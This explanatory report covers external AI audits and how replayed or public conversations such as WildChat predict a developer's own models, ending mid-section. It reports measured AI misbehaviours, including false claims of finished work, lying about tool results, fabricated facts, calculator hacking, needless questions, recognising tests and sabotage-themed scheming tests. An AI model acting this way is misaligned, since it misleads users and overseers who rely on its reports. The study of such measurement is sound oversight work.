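# Representative data for external AI audits, and how well public conversations predict a developer's own models

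## What an audit of real-world behaviour has to estimate

Companies that train large language models test them before release, and outside organisations test them too. Much of this testing measures ability, such as whether a model can write malware. An audit of real-world behaviour measures how often a model misbehaves when ordinary people use it. The *developer*, the company that trains and serves the model, can count these failures in its logs of users' conversations, known as *production traffic*. An *external auditor*, anyone outside the developer who assesses its models, usually cannot see these logs and has to estimate the count another way.

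The *prevalence* of a misbehaviour is the share of a model's answers that show it. For example, a user might paste a long document into a chatbot and ask it to check every reference, and the model might reply that all the references are fine when it has looked at only three. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), classes this as "misrepresenting work completion", which covers any answer that claims to have finished a task, or answered a question, without doing so. In ChatGPT conversations from two weeks of March 2026, its measured prevalence was 259.1 per 100,000 answers (about one in 386) for GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's new model.

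The figure of 259.1 depends on both GPT-5.4 and the conversations it was used in. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model misreports its work in 100 of every 100,000 answers to simple questions, and in 1,000 of every 100,000 answers to long coding tasks. If coding tasks make up a tenth of its traffic and simple questions the rest, the overall prevalence is 190 per 100,000. If coding grows to four tenths, the prevalence rises to 460 per 100,000, even though the model hasn't changed.

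Real rates of misbehaviour change even while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week within a single deployment than from one GPT-5-series model to the next, although the misbehaviours that varied most differed more between models. Users probably did not cause all of the week-to-week variation, because OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks.

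### Replaying conversations

An auditor can separate the model's influence from that of the conversations by holding the conversations fixed and changing the model. The auditor picks a user's message at random from production traffic and deletes everything after it. The conversation up to and including that message is the *prefix*. A different model then generates the next answer from the prefix, a step called *replay*, or resampling. Finally, the *grader*, a language model with a fixed prompt, labels each new answer as showing the misbehaviour or not. OpenAI runs this procedure on its own recent traffic to forecast how a model will behave after release, and calls it *deployment simulation*.

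Williams and colleagues write $r_c(X \to Y)$ for the rate of misbehaviour $c$ when model $X$ answers prefixes from the deployment of model $Y$. The arrow runs from the model that answers to the source of the conversations. The rate that an audit is after is $r_c(X)$, the realised rate once $X$ is serving its own users. Let $q_c(X,h)$ be the chance that the grader marks $X$'s answer to prefix $h$ as a case of $c$, and let $D_Y(h)$ be the share of prefix $h$ in $Y$'s traffic. Then

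$$r_c(X \to Y) = \sum_h D_Y(h)\,q_c(X,h), \qquad r_c(X) = \sum_h D_X(h)\,q_c(X,h).$$

The two sums share the same term for the model's behaviour and differ only in their weights. So replay gives the right answer if $Y$'s users and $X$'s users bring the same mix of conversations, or if their mixes elicit the behaviour from $X$ equally often. The second condition is weaker, which is why old or unusual conversations can sometimes give the right answer.

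An auditor without production traffic takes the prefixes from a *public proxy*, a published collection of conversations such as WildChat ($W$). Researchers gathered WildChat from volunteers using ChatGPT's models in 2023 and 2024. The auditor measures $r_c(X \to W)$ and hopes it is close to $r_c(X)$.

The notation helps separate changes in users from changes in the model, as OpenAI's "lying about tools" category shows. The grader counts answers that misstate what a tool returned or invent a result. The rate in ChatGPT was 65.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 and 206.8 with GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 answered conversation prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, the rate was 198.2. This reproduces nearly the whole rise, which suggests that the model changed the rate, not the users. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI ran its replays through different software from the one that served ChatGPT.

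That difference in software matters because the two sums share a term only if the model behaves the same way in the replay as in the product. Users always reach the model through a *serving stack*, which includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools, the safety filters and the settings that control how the model picks its words. Changing the stack may change $q_c$. Replay also covers only one answer. The earlier answers in a prefix came from $Y$, and with $X$ the conversation might have gone differently by then. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful gain, so they simulated only one.

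The grader also introduces error. Every rate above is a rate of positive labels, so changing the grader or rewording its prompt would change the numbers. Some labels also depend on the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model produces before its answer, which developers usually hide from outsiders in raw form. For example, OpenAI's category "fabricated facts" covers information that an answer presents as true although the chain of thought indicates that it is not. An outsider who sees only the final answer can notice a false statement but cannot tell whether the model's reasoning had already identified it as false.

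### How far off is an estimate?

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) notes that the measured rates span about four orders of magnitude. Over such a range, the plain difference between a forecast and the realised rate is misleading. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4's misrepresented work was 281.2 per 100,000 against a realised 259.1, a gap of 22.1, but the forecast was only about 9% too high. Its forecast for extremist content was 1.3 against a realised 4.6, a gap of only 3.3, but it predicted less than a third of the cases that occurred.

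*Multiplicative error* puts the two in the sensible order. It is the larger rate divided by the smaller:

$$\max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2},\ \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right).$$

The forecast for misrepresented work has an error of about 1.1×, the one for extremism about 3.5×. In the example given in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the true rate is 10 per 100,000, and estimates of 15 and of 6.67 are both off by 1.5×. (That was also the median error of OpenAI's own forecasts.)

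The measure doesn't work when a rate is zero, so Williams and colleagues smooth their counts, turning $K$ cases in $N$ answers into a rate of $(K+\tfrac{1}{2})/(N+1)$. Zero cases in 100,000 answers then becomes a rate of about 0.5 per 100,000, so for the rarest misbehaviours the reported error partly reflects this convention. The measure also treats underestimates and overestimates alike. Half the true rate and double the true rate both score 2×, but an auditor who publishes half the true rate makes a product look safer than it is.

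### Frequency estimates and stress tests

Everything so far depends on a representative sample, one in which each conversation appears about as often as it does in real use. Most safety tests use prompts that somebody chose because they were likely to cause trouble. These include hand-written scenarios, prompts from red-teaming (in which people attack a model on purpose to find its failures), and real conversations that earlier models handled badly.

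OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are of this last sort. In the system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety document that accompanies a release), OpenAI warns that error rates on them "are not representative of average production traffic". GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21.0% of the challenging harassment prompts, while harassment appeared in 0.06% of its answers in ChatGPT (63.4 per 100,000). Both figures are correct, although the first is more than 300 times the second.

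The two kinds of number do not always rise and fall together. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, unsafe answers to the challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in ChatGPT fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. A model may also detect that a test is artificial and behave differently as a result, a concern evaluators raised in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

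Audits still need stress tests because a representative sample will probably miss very rare failures. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a failure with a true rate of 3 per 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 sampled answers. At lower rates, the chance falls quickly. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but a service that handles a billion conversations would still produce about a hundred of them. How often a failure occurs does not indicate how severe it is, and a hundred cases of working help with a biological weapon would be far too many. OpenAI presents deployment simulation as a complement to red-teaming and targeted tests, and the lowest rate it could measure in its own experiments was about 1 in 200,000 messages.

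Developers use stress tests on each other's models for the same reason. When OpenAI and Anthropic did so, Anthropic said, in remarks quoted by VentureBeat, that its tests looked at high-stakes simulated situations "rather than ordinary use cases" because such simulations can expose behaviour that testing with real users is less likely to catch.

An auditor could combine the two methods by deliberately oversampling conversations that look likely to go wrong, then giving each result less weight in proportion to the oversampling. Williams and colleagues propose this as future work. It would let a sample of the same size cover more of the rare cases, but it cannot reveal a failure that depends on a new tool or ability that the old conversations give the model no chance to use.

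An audit therefore needs both representative and adversarial prompts, because they support different claims. Whether a new model misreports its work less often than the old one is a question of frequency, which adversarial prompts can't settle, however many are used. The claim that a model will not help build a weapon is about the worst case, and a random sample with no failures is only weak evidence for it. OpenAI now reports the two separately, with one set of results for challenging prompts and another for representative prompts in the GPT-5.5 system card. Outsiders can write their own challenging prompts, but they have much more trouble obtaining representative ones.

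### Who the outside auditors are, and what they can see

Few organisations carry out external AI audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the specialised private evaluators, and the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the government bodies. Academic groups, audit firms and occasionally rival developers also do this work.

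What these auditors can find out depends on their access. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, normally through an API (an interface that lets a program query the model). Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought, and white-box access includes its weights (learned parameters) and internal computations. Brundage and colleagues put logs in a separate class, "outside-the-box" access, together with training data and internal documents. Without logs, an auditor could have a complete copy of the weights and still not know what people ask the model. Brundage and colleagues report that most evaluators had only black-box API access at the end of 2025. OpenAI admitted embedded assessors from four organisations in November 2026, but the list of resources available to them, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement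 with four firms*, does not include users' conversations.

Deeper access to the model probably wouldn't make up for the missing conversations if the aim is to estimate a rate. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated auditors with varying amounts of model access, queries and computing power. Extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access when the task was to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differ between two groups of people. Deeper access was decisive for a different task, catching a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The first task loosely resembles estimating prevalence, since both concern an average over many cases. But the models were 1,650 small classifiers trained on synthetic data, and the experiment varied the number of queries, not whether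 they resembled real use.

Auditors can struggle even to run enough queries. To observe events that occur a few times per 100,000 answers, an auditor needs roughly 100,000 answers, all from the same model. According to Brundage and colleagues, the obstacles include very low rate limits, updates in the middle of a test, and providers that switch to a weaker version under heavy load without telling anyone. Time is also short. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and received four. An API call also may not pass through the same serving stack as a conversation in the consumer product, so even a perfect set of prefixes would leave some doubt about the result.

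An outsider can still replay public conversations through the API, grade the final answers and offer $r_c(X \to W)$ as an estimate of $r_c(X)$. How much to rely on that estimate depends first on why the better evidence is private and whether all of it has to be. Users have a claim to confidentiality and developers have commercial secrets, and these two reasons may call for different remedies.

It is also uncertain whether a public proxy predicts a given developer's models. Sheahan and Carroll could check WildChat against ChatGPT's real rates because they had OpenAI's production data. But WildChat was collected from ChatGPT, and Williams and colleagues leave open whether it predicts OpenAI's models better than other developers' models. Only those other developers have the traffic needed to test how well it predicts theirs.

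The remaining question is what developers would have to disclose to make comparisons between them fair. If one company publishes a prevalence of 190 per 100,000 and another publishes 460, the second may have the worse model, or it may have the same model and more programmers among its users, as in the invented example above.

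## What developers can measure with their own traffic

A few weeks after releasing a model, a developer can count its failures in real conversations and check whether the forecast from deployment simulation was right. Outsiders cannot do this. Williams and colleagues did it for OpenAI's models, so their results show how accurate such forecasts are when the forecaster has nearly all the useful evidence.

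### From old conversations to a checked forecast

Deployment simulation has five steps. The first two are the sampling and replay described earlier, using prefixes from one product's recent traffic, such as ChatGPT's.

In the third step, an automated pipeline audits the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. This must happen before counting, because a grader can only count failures that somebody has described. In the fourth step, OpenAI adds the audit's findings to its list, then chooses and freezes a grader prompt for each item. The share of answers that a grader flags is the forecast, which OpenAI can consider when deciding whether to release the model.

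After a release, OpenAI runs the same frozen graders on the new model's real conversations. It checks whether the audit missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each known kind became more or less common as predicted, and how close the forecast rates were. Rewording a grader between the forecast and the check might make a bad forecast look accurate.

Williams and colleagues applied this procedure to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four are "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. The team tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine cover misaligned behaviour and signs that the model is treating the conversation as a test. GPT-5 Thinking labelled only the last answer in each conversation. The team made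 60 forecasts, one for the rate of each category in GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It made the 40 for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, and only the 20 for GPT-5.4 without having seen the outcomes.

A forecast is only useful if it beats a method that takes less work, and the team compared its forecasts with two alternatives. One was Challenging Prompts, a deliberately difficult test set that OpenAI introduced after its earlier tests had become too easy to show progress. The other was the previous-rate baseline, which requires no testing because it assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one did.

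### Forecasts and outcomes

Across the 60 forecasts, predicted and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was 1.5×. Both figures are less impressive than they sound. Some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and their ranking changes little from one model to the next, so any forecaster who knows the ranking will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the paper's rounded rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for copying GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5× for both.

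The two methods went wrong in different places, as these rates per 100,000 answers from Williams and colleagues show:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, realised | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
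| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first three rows, the simulation came closer to the truth than GPT-5.2's old rate did, while the old rate was closer in the other four. Confirmation hacking means asking the user needless questions instead of doing the task.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do a calculation while behaving as though it had searched the web. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

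The simulation was better than the Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among the disallowed-content categories that the Challenging Prompts also cover, the real rate changed by at least 1.5× from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Part of that gap comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the 13 cases. No model gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so the Challenging Prompts predicted no change, and the team counted this as wrong each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the Challenging Prompts in seven. When smaller changes count as well, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

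The direction of a change in rate may be easier to predict than the rate itself because the simulation's errors are similar for both models. The real rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the simulated rate rose from 0.8 to 1.3. The simulation badly underestimated the increase, but it would have given OpenAI a reason to investigate.

The audit step has less evidence behind it. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, is the only significant new misalignment the team knows of in this traffic. The audit detected it when the team ran a retrospective test on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new misalignment would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 answers, and its audit of the real conversations found none. A sample of 700,000 would contain about 20 cases at that rate, and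 the team assumed that its audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is that the audit detected calculator hacking, which was unusually common in GPT-5.1.

### The comparison with last month's rates

The team's primary hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than the previous-rate baseline, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66).

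For this test, the team scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If a forecast gives a misbehaviour the probability $p$, and the graders then find $K$ cases in $N$ answers, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\Big].$$

Lower scores are better, and on average a forecaster does best by stating the true rate. The team subtracted the baseline's score from the simulation's in each category and averaged the 20 differences. To judge the result, it recalculated the average with the signs of the differences flipped in every possible combination. In about 66% of the combinations, the average was at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed average.

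The simulation beat the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. A few common misbehaviours dominate that average. Leaving out fabricated facts would put the simulation ahead, while leaving out "lying about tools", where it did best, would make its deficit about two and a half times as large. Because single categories affect the result this much, the test can't show which method is better. But for GPT-5.4, a developer would have forecast about as well by reusing 20 old numbers as by replaying its traffic.

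Williams and colleagues give two explanations. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which favors a baseline that predicts no change. The simulation also has a roughly fixed bias, which matters most when the change is small. The simulation had lower multiplicative error than the baseline in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5×, but in only three of the nine where it changed less.

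OpenAI's post about the method reports the comparison only for the categories that changed, because OpenAI considers these the most important to a release decision. That reason has some merit, since a baseline that always predicts no change can never warn of one. But nobody knows before release which categories will change, and choosing them afterwards necessarily puts a no-change forecast at a disadvantage. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% against 54% result but omits the failed test.

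The baseline also can't predict a misbehaviour that has no previous rate. For example, copying GPT-5's rates could not have revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. On this evidence, replaying traffic is most useful for finding new failures and large changes, and adds little to the estimate of a rate that is holding steady.

### Changes to the registered forecasts

OpenAI registered its forecasts and statistical tests in advance, which makes it harder to adjust either to suit the results, but the forecasts changed twice after registration.

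Williams and colleagues date the first registration to 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. However, they planned to measure from seven to 21 days after release, and their sample runs from 12 to 26 March, which would put the release on 5 March, a day before the registration. A difference in time zones might explain this. After the release, the team made its replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, keeping the same categories, measurement window and tests. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the final forecasts were blind, but they came about six weeks too late to inform the release.

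After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in what it had registered, both of which had favoured the simulation. An error in the code had weakened the Challenging Prompts estimates. The team had also recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous-rate baseline look worse than it was.

The results at each stage, which Williams and colleagues publish side by side, were as follows:

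| Stage | Wins against previous rates | p | Wins against Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March forecasts | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April forecasts | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The simulation never significantly beat the previous rates. Only the forecasts from before the release were made under the conditions the method is meant for, and they did not significantly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the data.

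The comparison may also understate how well the Challenging Prompts can forecast. To convert scores on these prompts into forecast rates, the team fitted a separate line for each category to the logarithms of three earlier models' scores and real rates. Three points are very few for a line with two free parameters. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted line forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, while the real rate was 11.4.

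### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast for GPT-5.4 can fail because GPT-5.2's users brought different conversations, or because GPT-5.4 behaves differently in the replay software than in ChatGPT. OpenAI could tell these apart once it had GPT-5.4's real traffic, by having GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own deployment. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate then splits into two factors:

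$$\frac{r_c(5.4\to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4)} \;=\; \frac{r_c(5.4\to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4\to 5.4)}\;\times\;\frac{r_c(5.4\to 5.4)}{r_c(5.4)}.$$

The first factor on the right measures the error from using an older model's conversations, because only the prefixes differ between its numerator and denominator. The second factor measures the error from the serving stack, because it compares GPT-5.4 in the replay with GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT on the same kind of traffic. The two errors can cancel, so a forecast can be exactly right by luck, for example if old prefixes double the rate and the replay software halves it.

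Williams and colleagues found that the serving stack caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5×, instead of 21×. They suspect the main cause was a difference in sampling software, which they say they have since fixed. Tools remain hard to reproduce when they depend on websites or files that change.

This is fairly good news for OpenAI, because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what its users will ask. It is less encouraging for outsiders, who would have to imitate a serving stack they can't inspect. The error from prefixes was small, but GPT-5.2's conversations date from December and January, GPT-5.4's from March, and both sets come from the same product. This result doesn't show how much accuracy is lost with prefixes that are several years old or from another company's users.

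The team took prefixes from a long period of GPT-5.2 traffic to get broad coverage, but later concluded that prefixes from the most recent weeks might have reduced the error further.

### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Replayed conversations should give a model fewer clues that it is in a test, because real people wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation looked like real use or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test (a test for behavior such as deception or sabotage), and for any reasoning about how the model is being overseen, which they call metagaming.

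| Share of conversations | Real traffic | Simulation | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.89–100% |
| Model states that it is being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.20–26.80% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87–76.03% | 0.84–29.06% |

On all three measures, the simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic, and where the two differed, there was less awareness of testing in the simulation. The traditional tests were easy to identify, largely because of their format, such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called "solution.py". When the detector misclassified real traffic as a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

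The 26.80% in the table pools 15 tests for scheming, in which a model gets an opportunity to pursue hidden aims. Most of it comes from the largest test, which concerns the sabotage of a safety evaluation. GPT-5.2 stated that it was being tested in 43.68% of the samples from that test, but in none of the samples from eight others. Traditional tests therefore vary widely in how often the model says it is being tested, although the detector recognised nearly all of them as tests when prompted.

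The comparison also favours the simulation in one respect, because GPT-5.2 was answering prefixes from its own deployment. A new model has to continue an older model's conversation, and the change of style might help it recognise the test. The figures also don't show that the simulation is harder to recognise than OpenAI's Challenging Prompts. OpenAI notes that many of its traditional tests also come from real traffic and don't have this problem.

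### What the developer keeps to itself

OpenAI's results depended on data and tools that an external auditor would normally lack. OpenAI had the serving stack that produced the real answers, recent prefixes from the same product, and the raw chain of thought, which its graders used to judge misaligned behaviour. It had already validated its graders for its system cards, whereas an auditor can write graders but has no production answers to test them on.

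It also had the outcomes from GPT-5.4's real traffic. Without them, the forecast of 1.7 for calculator hacking would have looked as trustworthy as the forecast of 198.2 for lying about tools. An outsider can't even compute the previous-rate baseline unless the developer publishes the old rates.

Developers' private records also include users' reactions, which replay can't recreate because it stops after the model's answer. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used these reactions to find failures nobody had thought to look for. Reasoning models searched past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood got worse, then assessed whether something ChatGPT had done might explain it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

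Some of these failures show up only in the user's next message. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't specify whether to delete whole rows. The model's code deleted whole rows, and the user replied that all the data was gone. A grader given only the code might have passed it. In another conversation, the model wrote that it would work in the background, and the user waited for hours before the model wrote that it could not.

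Mood is a rough guide, because a user can be upset for reasons unrelated to the model or pleased with a wrong answer. Sheahan uses it only to choose which conversations to examine more closely, so this method finds kinds of failure but does not estimate how common they are.

### What the production sample leaves out

Sheahan and Carroll treat OpenAI's production rates as the ground truth against which to judge public data. These rates describe only part of what people do with OpenAI's models. The sample contains conversations from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving its models, so everyone who opted out is missing. Williams and colleagues also excluded:

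- Temporary Chats, a mode for conversations that users don't want to keep in their history
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- the API, through which other companies build products on the models
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- OpenAI's own employees
- conversations with file attachments, which the team's software could not process.

Several of these exclusions protect users or customers, so a developer could not responsibly drop them just to get a better sample, but they may still change the rates. The sample excludes a user who attaches a report as a file and asks ChatGPT to check every reference, though it could include one who pastes in the same report. People may choose a Temporary Chat because the subject is sensitive. Business customers and programmers probably set longer tasks, which give a model more opportunities to misreport its work.

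The paper doesn't report how much traffic the exclusions remove or the rates within that traffic, so the size and direction of the effect are unknown. In a hypothetical example, if the excluded traffic were as large as the rest and had three times the rate of some misbehaviour, the rate over all traffic would be double the published one. OpenAI has looked at one of the missing areas separately. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, Sol. But internal tasks may not resemble those of paying customers.

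The same graders label both the simulated and the real answers. If a grader misses half of all cases in both sets, the forecast and the measured rate will both be halved, and the forecast will still look accurate. Agreement between the two therefore shows that the replay resembles production when graded this way, but not that the labels are correct. The misalignment graders also rely on a chain of thought that reveals what the model is doing. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions, in which case the developer's own count would miss cases too.

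## How public conversation datasets are made and whom they leave out

WildChat is the best-known public substitute for a developer's logs. Its users typed into a free website run by researchers, which sent their messages to OpenAI's models through the API. They weren't using ChatGPT itself, although WildChat's subtitle includes the phrase "ChatGPT interaction logs".

For *WILDCHAT*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two chatbots, one using GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site where people share machine-learning models and datasets. The chatbots were free and required no account. Before typing anything, visitors had to accept an agreement about data collection and then confirm, in a second window, that the researchers could publish what they wrote. The one-million-conversation version of the dataset runs from 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024.

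### The contents of WildChat

That version has 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. Conversations average 2.5 turns (a turn is one user message and the model's reply), and 59% have only one. About a quarter of the conversations are with GPT-4 and the rest are with GPT-3.5. The team suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 for budget reasons, so all conversations from those months are with GPT-3.5. English makes up 53% of turns, Chinese 13% and Russian 12%.

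Each WildChat conversation comes with the time, the model's version, the user's country and state, some browser details and a hash of the IP address. The hash is a code that hides the address but is always the same for that address, so researchers can group conversations that probably came from one person. Much of the later criticism of WildChat depends on this metadata.

Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic toxicity filters over the dataset. They found that 10.5% of user messages were flagged by at least one filter but only 3.7% by both, so the measured toxic share depends a good deal on the filter. Of the messages that OpenAI's filter flagged, 88.5% were sexual. Some users also pasted in jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. The most common one appears 3,903 times, from just 211 users.

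A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 and includes conversations with newer models such as GPT-4o. Its public version holds about 3.2 million conversations. Kireyev (2026) notes in *RAW* that this version omits content flagged by moderation filters, which remains in a restricted version, WildChat-4.8M-Full. An auditor measuring hate or harassment would need the restricted version, because the conversations missing from the public one are probably the most likely to draw hateful or harassing answers from a model.

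### How users select themselves

The sample depends first on who comes across the website. Zhao and colleagues expected most visitors to have some connection with IT, and expected the Reddit communities that had shared the link to be overrepresented. *AI FICTION IN THE WILD* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) suggests other reasons for choosing a free chatbot with no login: having a low income, living in a country where ChatGPT is banned, or wanting to push the model into explicit or prohibited material. Some evidence supports the last two. Russia, China and Hong Kong account for 30% of users' locations, and the filters found plenty of explicit material.

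In a sample of 1,000 conversations, Zhao and colleagues' classifier labelled 62% of the opening requests as writing assistance or creative writing and 6.7% as coding, though they had expected many programming questions.

Asking for consent removes more people. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many visitors left at the consent screens, so nobody can say how they differed from those who stayed. Someone with a confidential contract to summarise had a good reason to leave. But some users who agreed to publication wrote erotica and, as Gupta and colleagues point out, disclosed sensitive personal details. Perhaps anonymity made people franker about sex, while the prospect of publication made them more careful about work. If so, WildChat would have too many of the prompts that lead to some misbehaviours and too few of those that lead to others.

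The researchers then used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web links. This protects people, though other researchers later found sensitive details that the software had missed. It also damages some tasks. For example, if a user pastes in a document and asks the model to check every reference, the model can't do so without the authors' names and the links. It might admit this, or it might falsely claim to have checked them, and do so more often than it would with the original document. Either way, the auditor is measuring the model's response to a different task from the one the user set.

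Finally, the website offered only a text box and a "Run" button. Users couldn't upload a spreadsheet or have the model browse the web, so they had little reason to write requests that needed those features.

### Heavy users and automated traffic

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) measured how far WildChat differs from the traffic of a mainstream product. They compared WildChat-4.8M with Microsoft's private logs of conversations with its Bing Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. One Copilot sample contained about 1,000 random conversations from each day. Another followed 11,905 users, with roughly equal numbers active on one day, two days and so on up to 50 or more. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to sort every conversation by purpose and subject.

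The subjects differed a great deal, even among users active on ten days or fewer:

| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat-4.8M |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |

Hicke and Tomlinson compared the full range of subjects using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows the more they differ. The divergence between WildChat and Copilot was 0.28 for Copilot's least active users and 0.19 for its most active ones. When they compared purposes instead of subjects, the figures were 0.34 and 0.26. WildChat's users therefore resemble Copilot's "power users" more than its occasional ones, but they aren't very close to either group.

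Copilot is an imperfect comparison, however, because it is part of Bing, a search engine, and some users only typed the name of a website they wanted to visit. The sample also covers only the English-language interface. Some of the gap therefore reflects what is unusual about Bing, and measuring how much WildChat differs from ChatGPT conversations overall requires ChatGPT's own logs.

A few very active users also have a large influence on WildChat. Gupta and colleagues had a language model classify about 573,000 English conversations and found that 34% asked for fiction. When they counted only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%. Among the users who requested fiction, 2% produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations.

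Limiting everyone to one conversation wouldn't make WildChat representative, because real products have heavy users too, and a developer's prevalence figure counts all the answers they receive. But in a service with hundreds of millions of users, no small group can have as much influence as it does in WildChat. The repeated habits of a few people also make WildChat less informative than its size suggests. When Kireyev estimated whether users give up after a model refuses a request, allowing for repeated users made the standard error 6.55 times as large in one set of 29,936 conversations from 10,130 users. The estimate was roughly as precise as one from 700 independent conversations. An estimate of prevalence may lose less precision, but the auditor should still group conversations by user when calculating its uncertainty.

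Some users in the larger release were probably programs, apparently because people used the free website as an API. Hicke and Tomlinson call a conversation templated if at least 100 conversations share its first 500 characters. They found 774 templates, which account for 39% of the public WildChat-4.8M. The most common, which appears 200,698 times, is an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a group chat. Others are for screening job advertisements or translating recipes.

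Most of this traffic arrived in bursts after September 2024. Hicke and Tomlinson excluded that period from their main analysis because the number of conversations was still abnormal after they removed the templates. A random sample of the whole public release would contain the Zexy prompt in about one of every 16 prefixes. Such a sample would poorly match the ChatGPT traffic that Williams and colleagues measured, which included no API traffic.

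### Changes over time and between groups

The sample also depends on which part of WildChat it comes from. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, divided WildChat's English opening messages by period, user type and region. They defined user types by when a person first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. They then compared samples of 1,000 prompts using MAUVE, a score close to 1 when two collections of text are similar and close to 0 when they are not.

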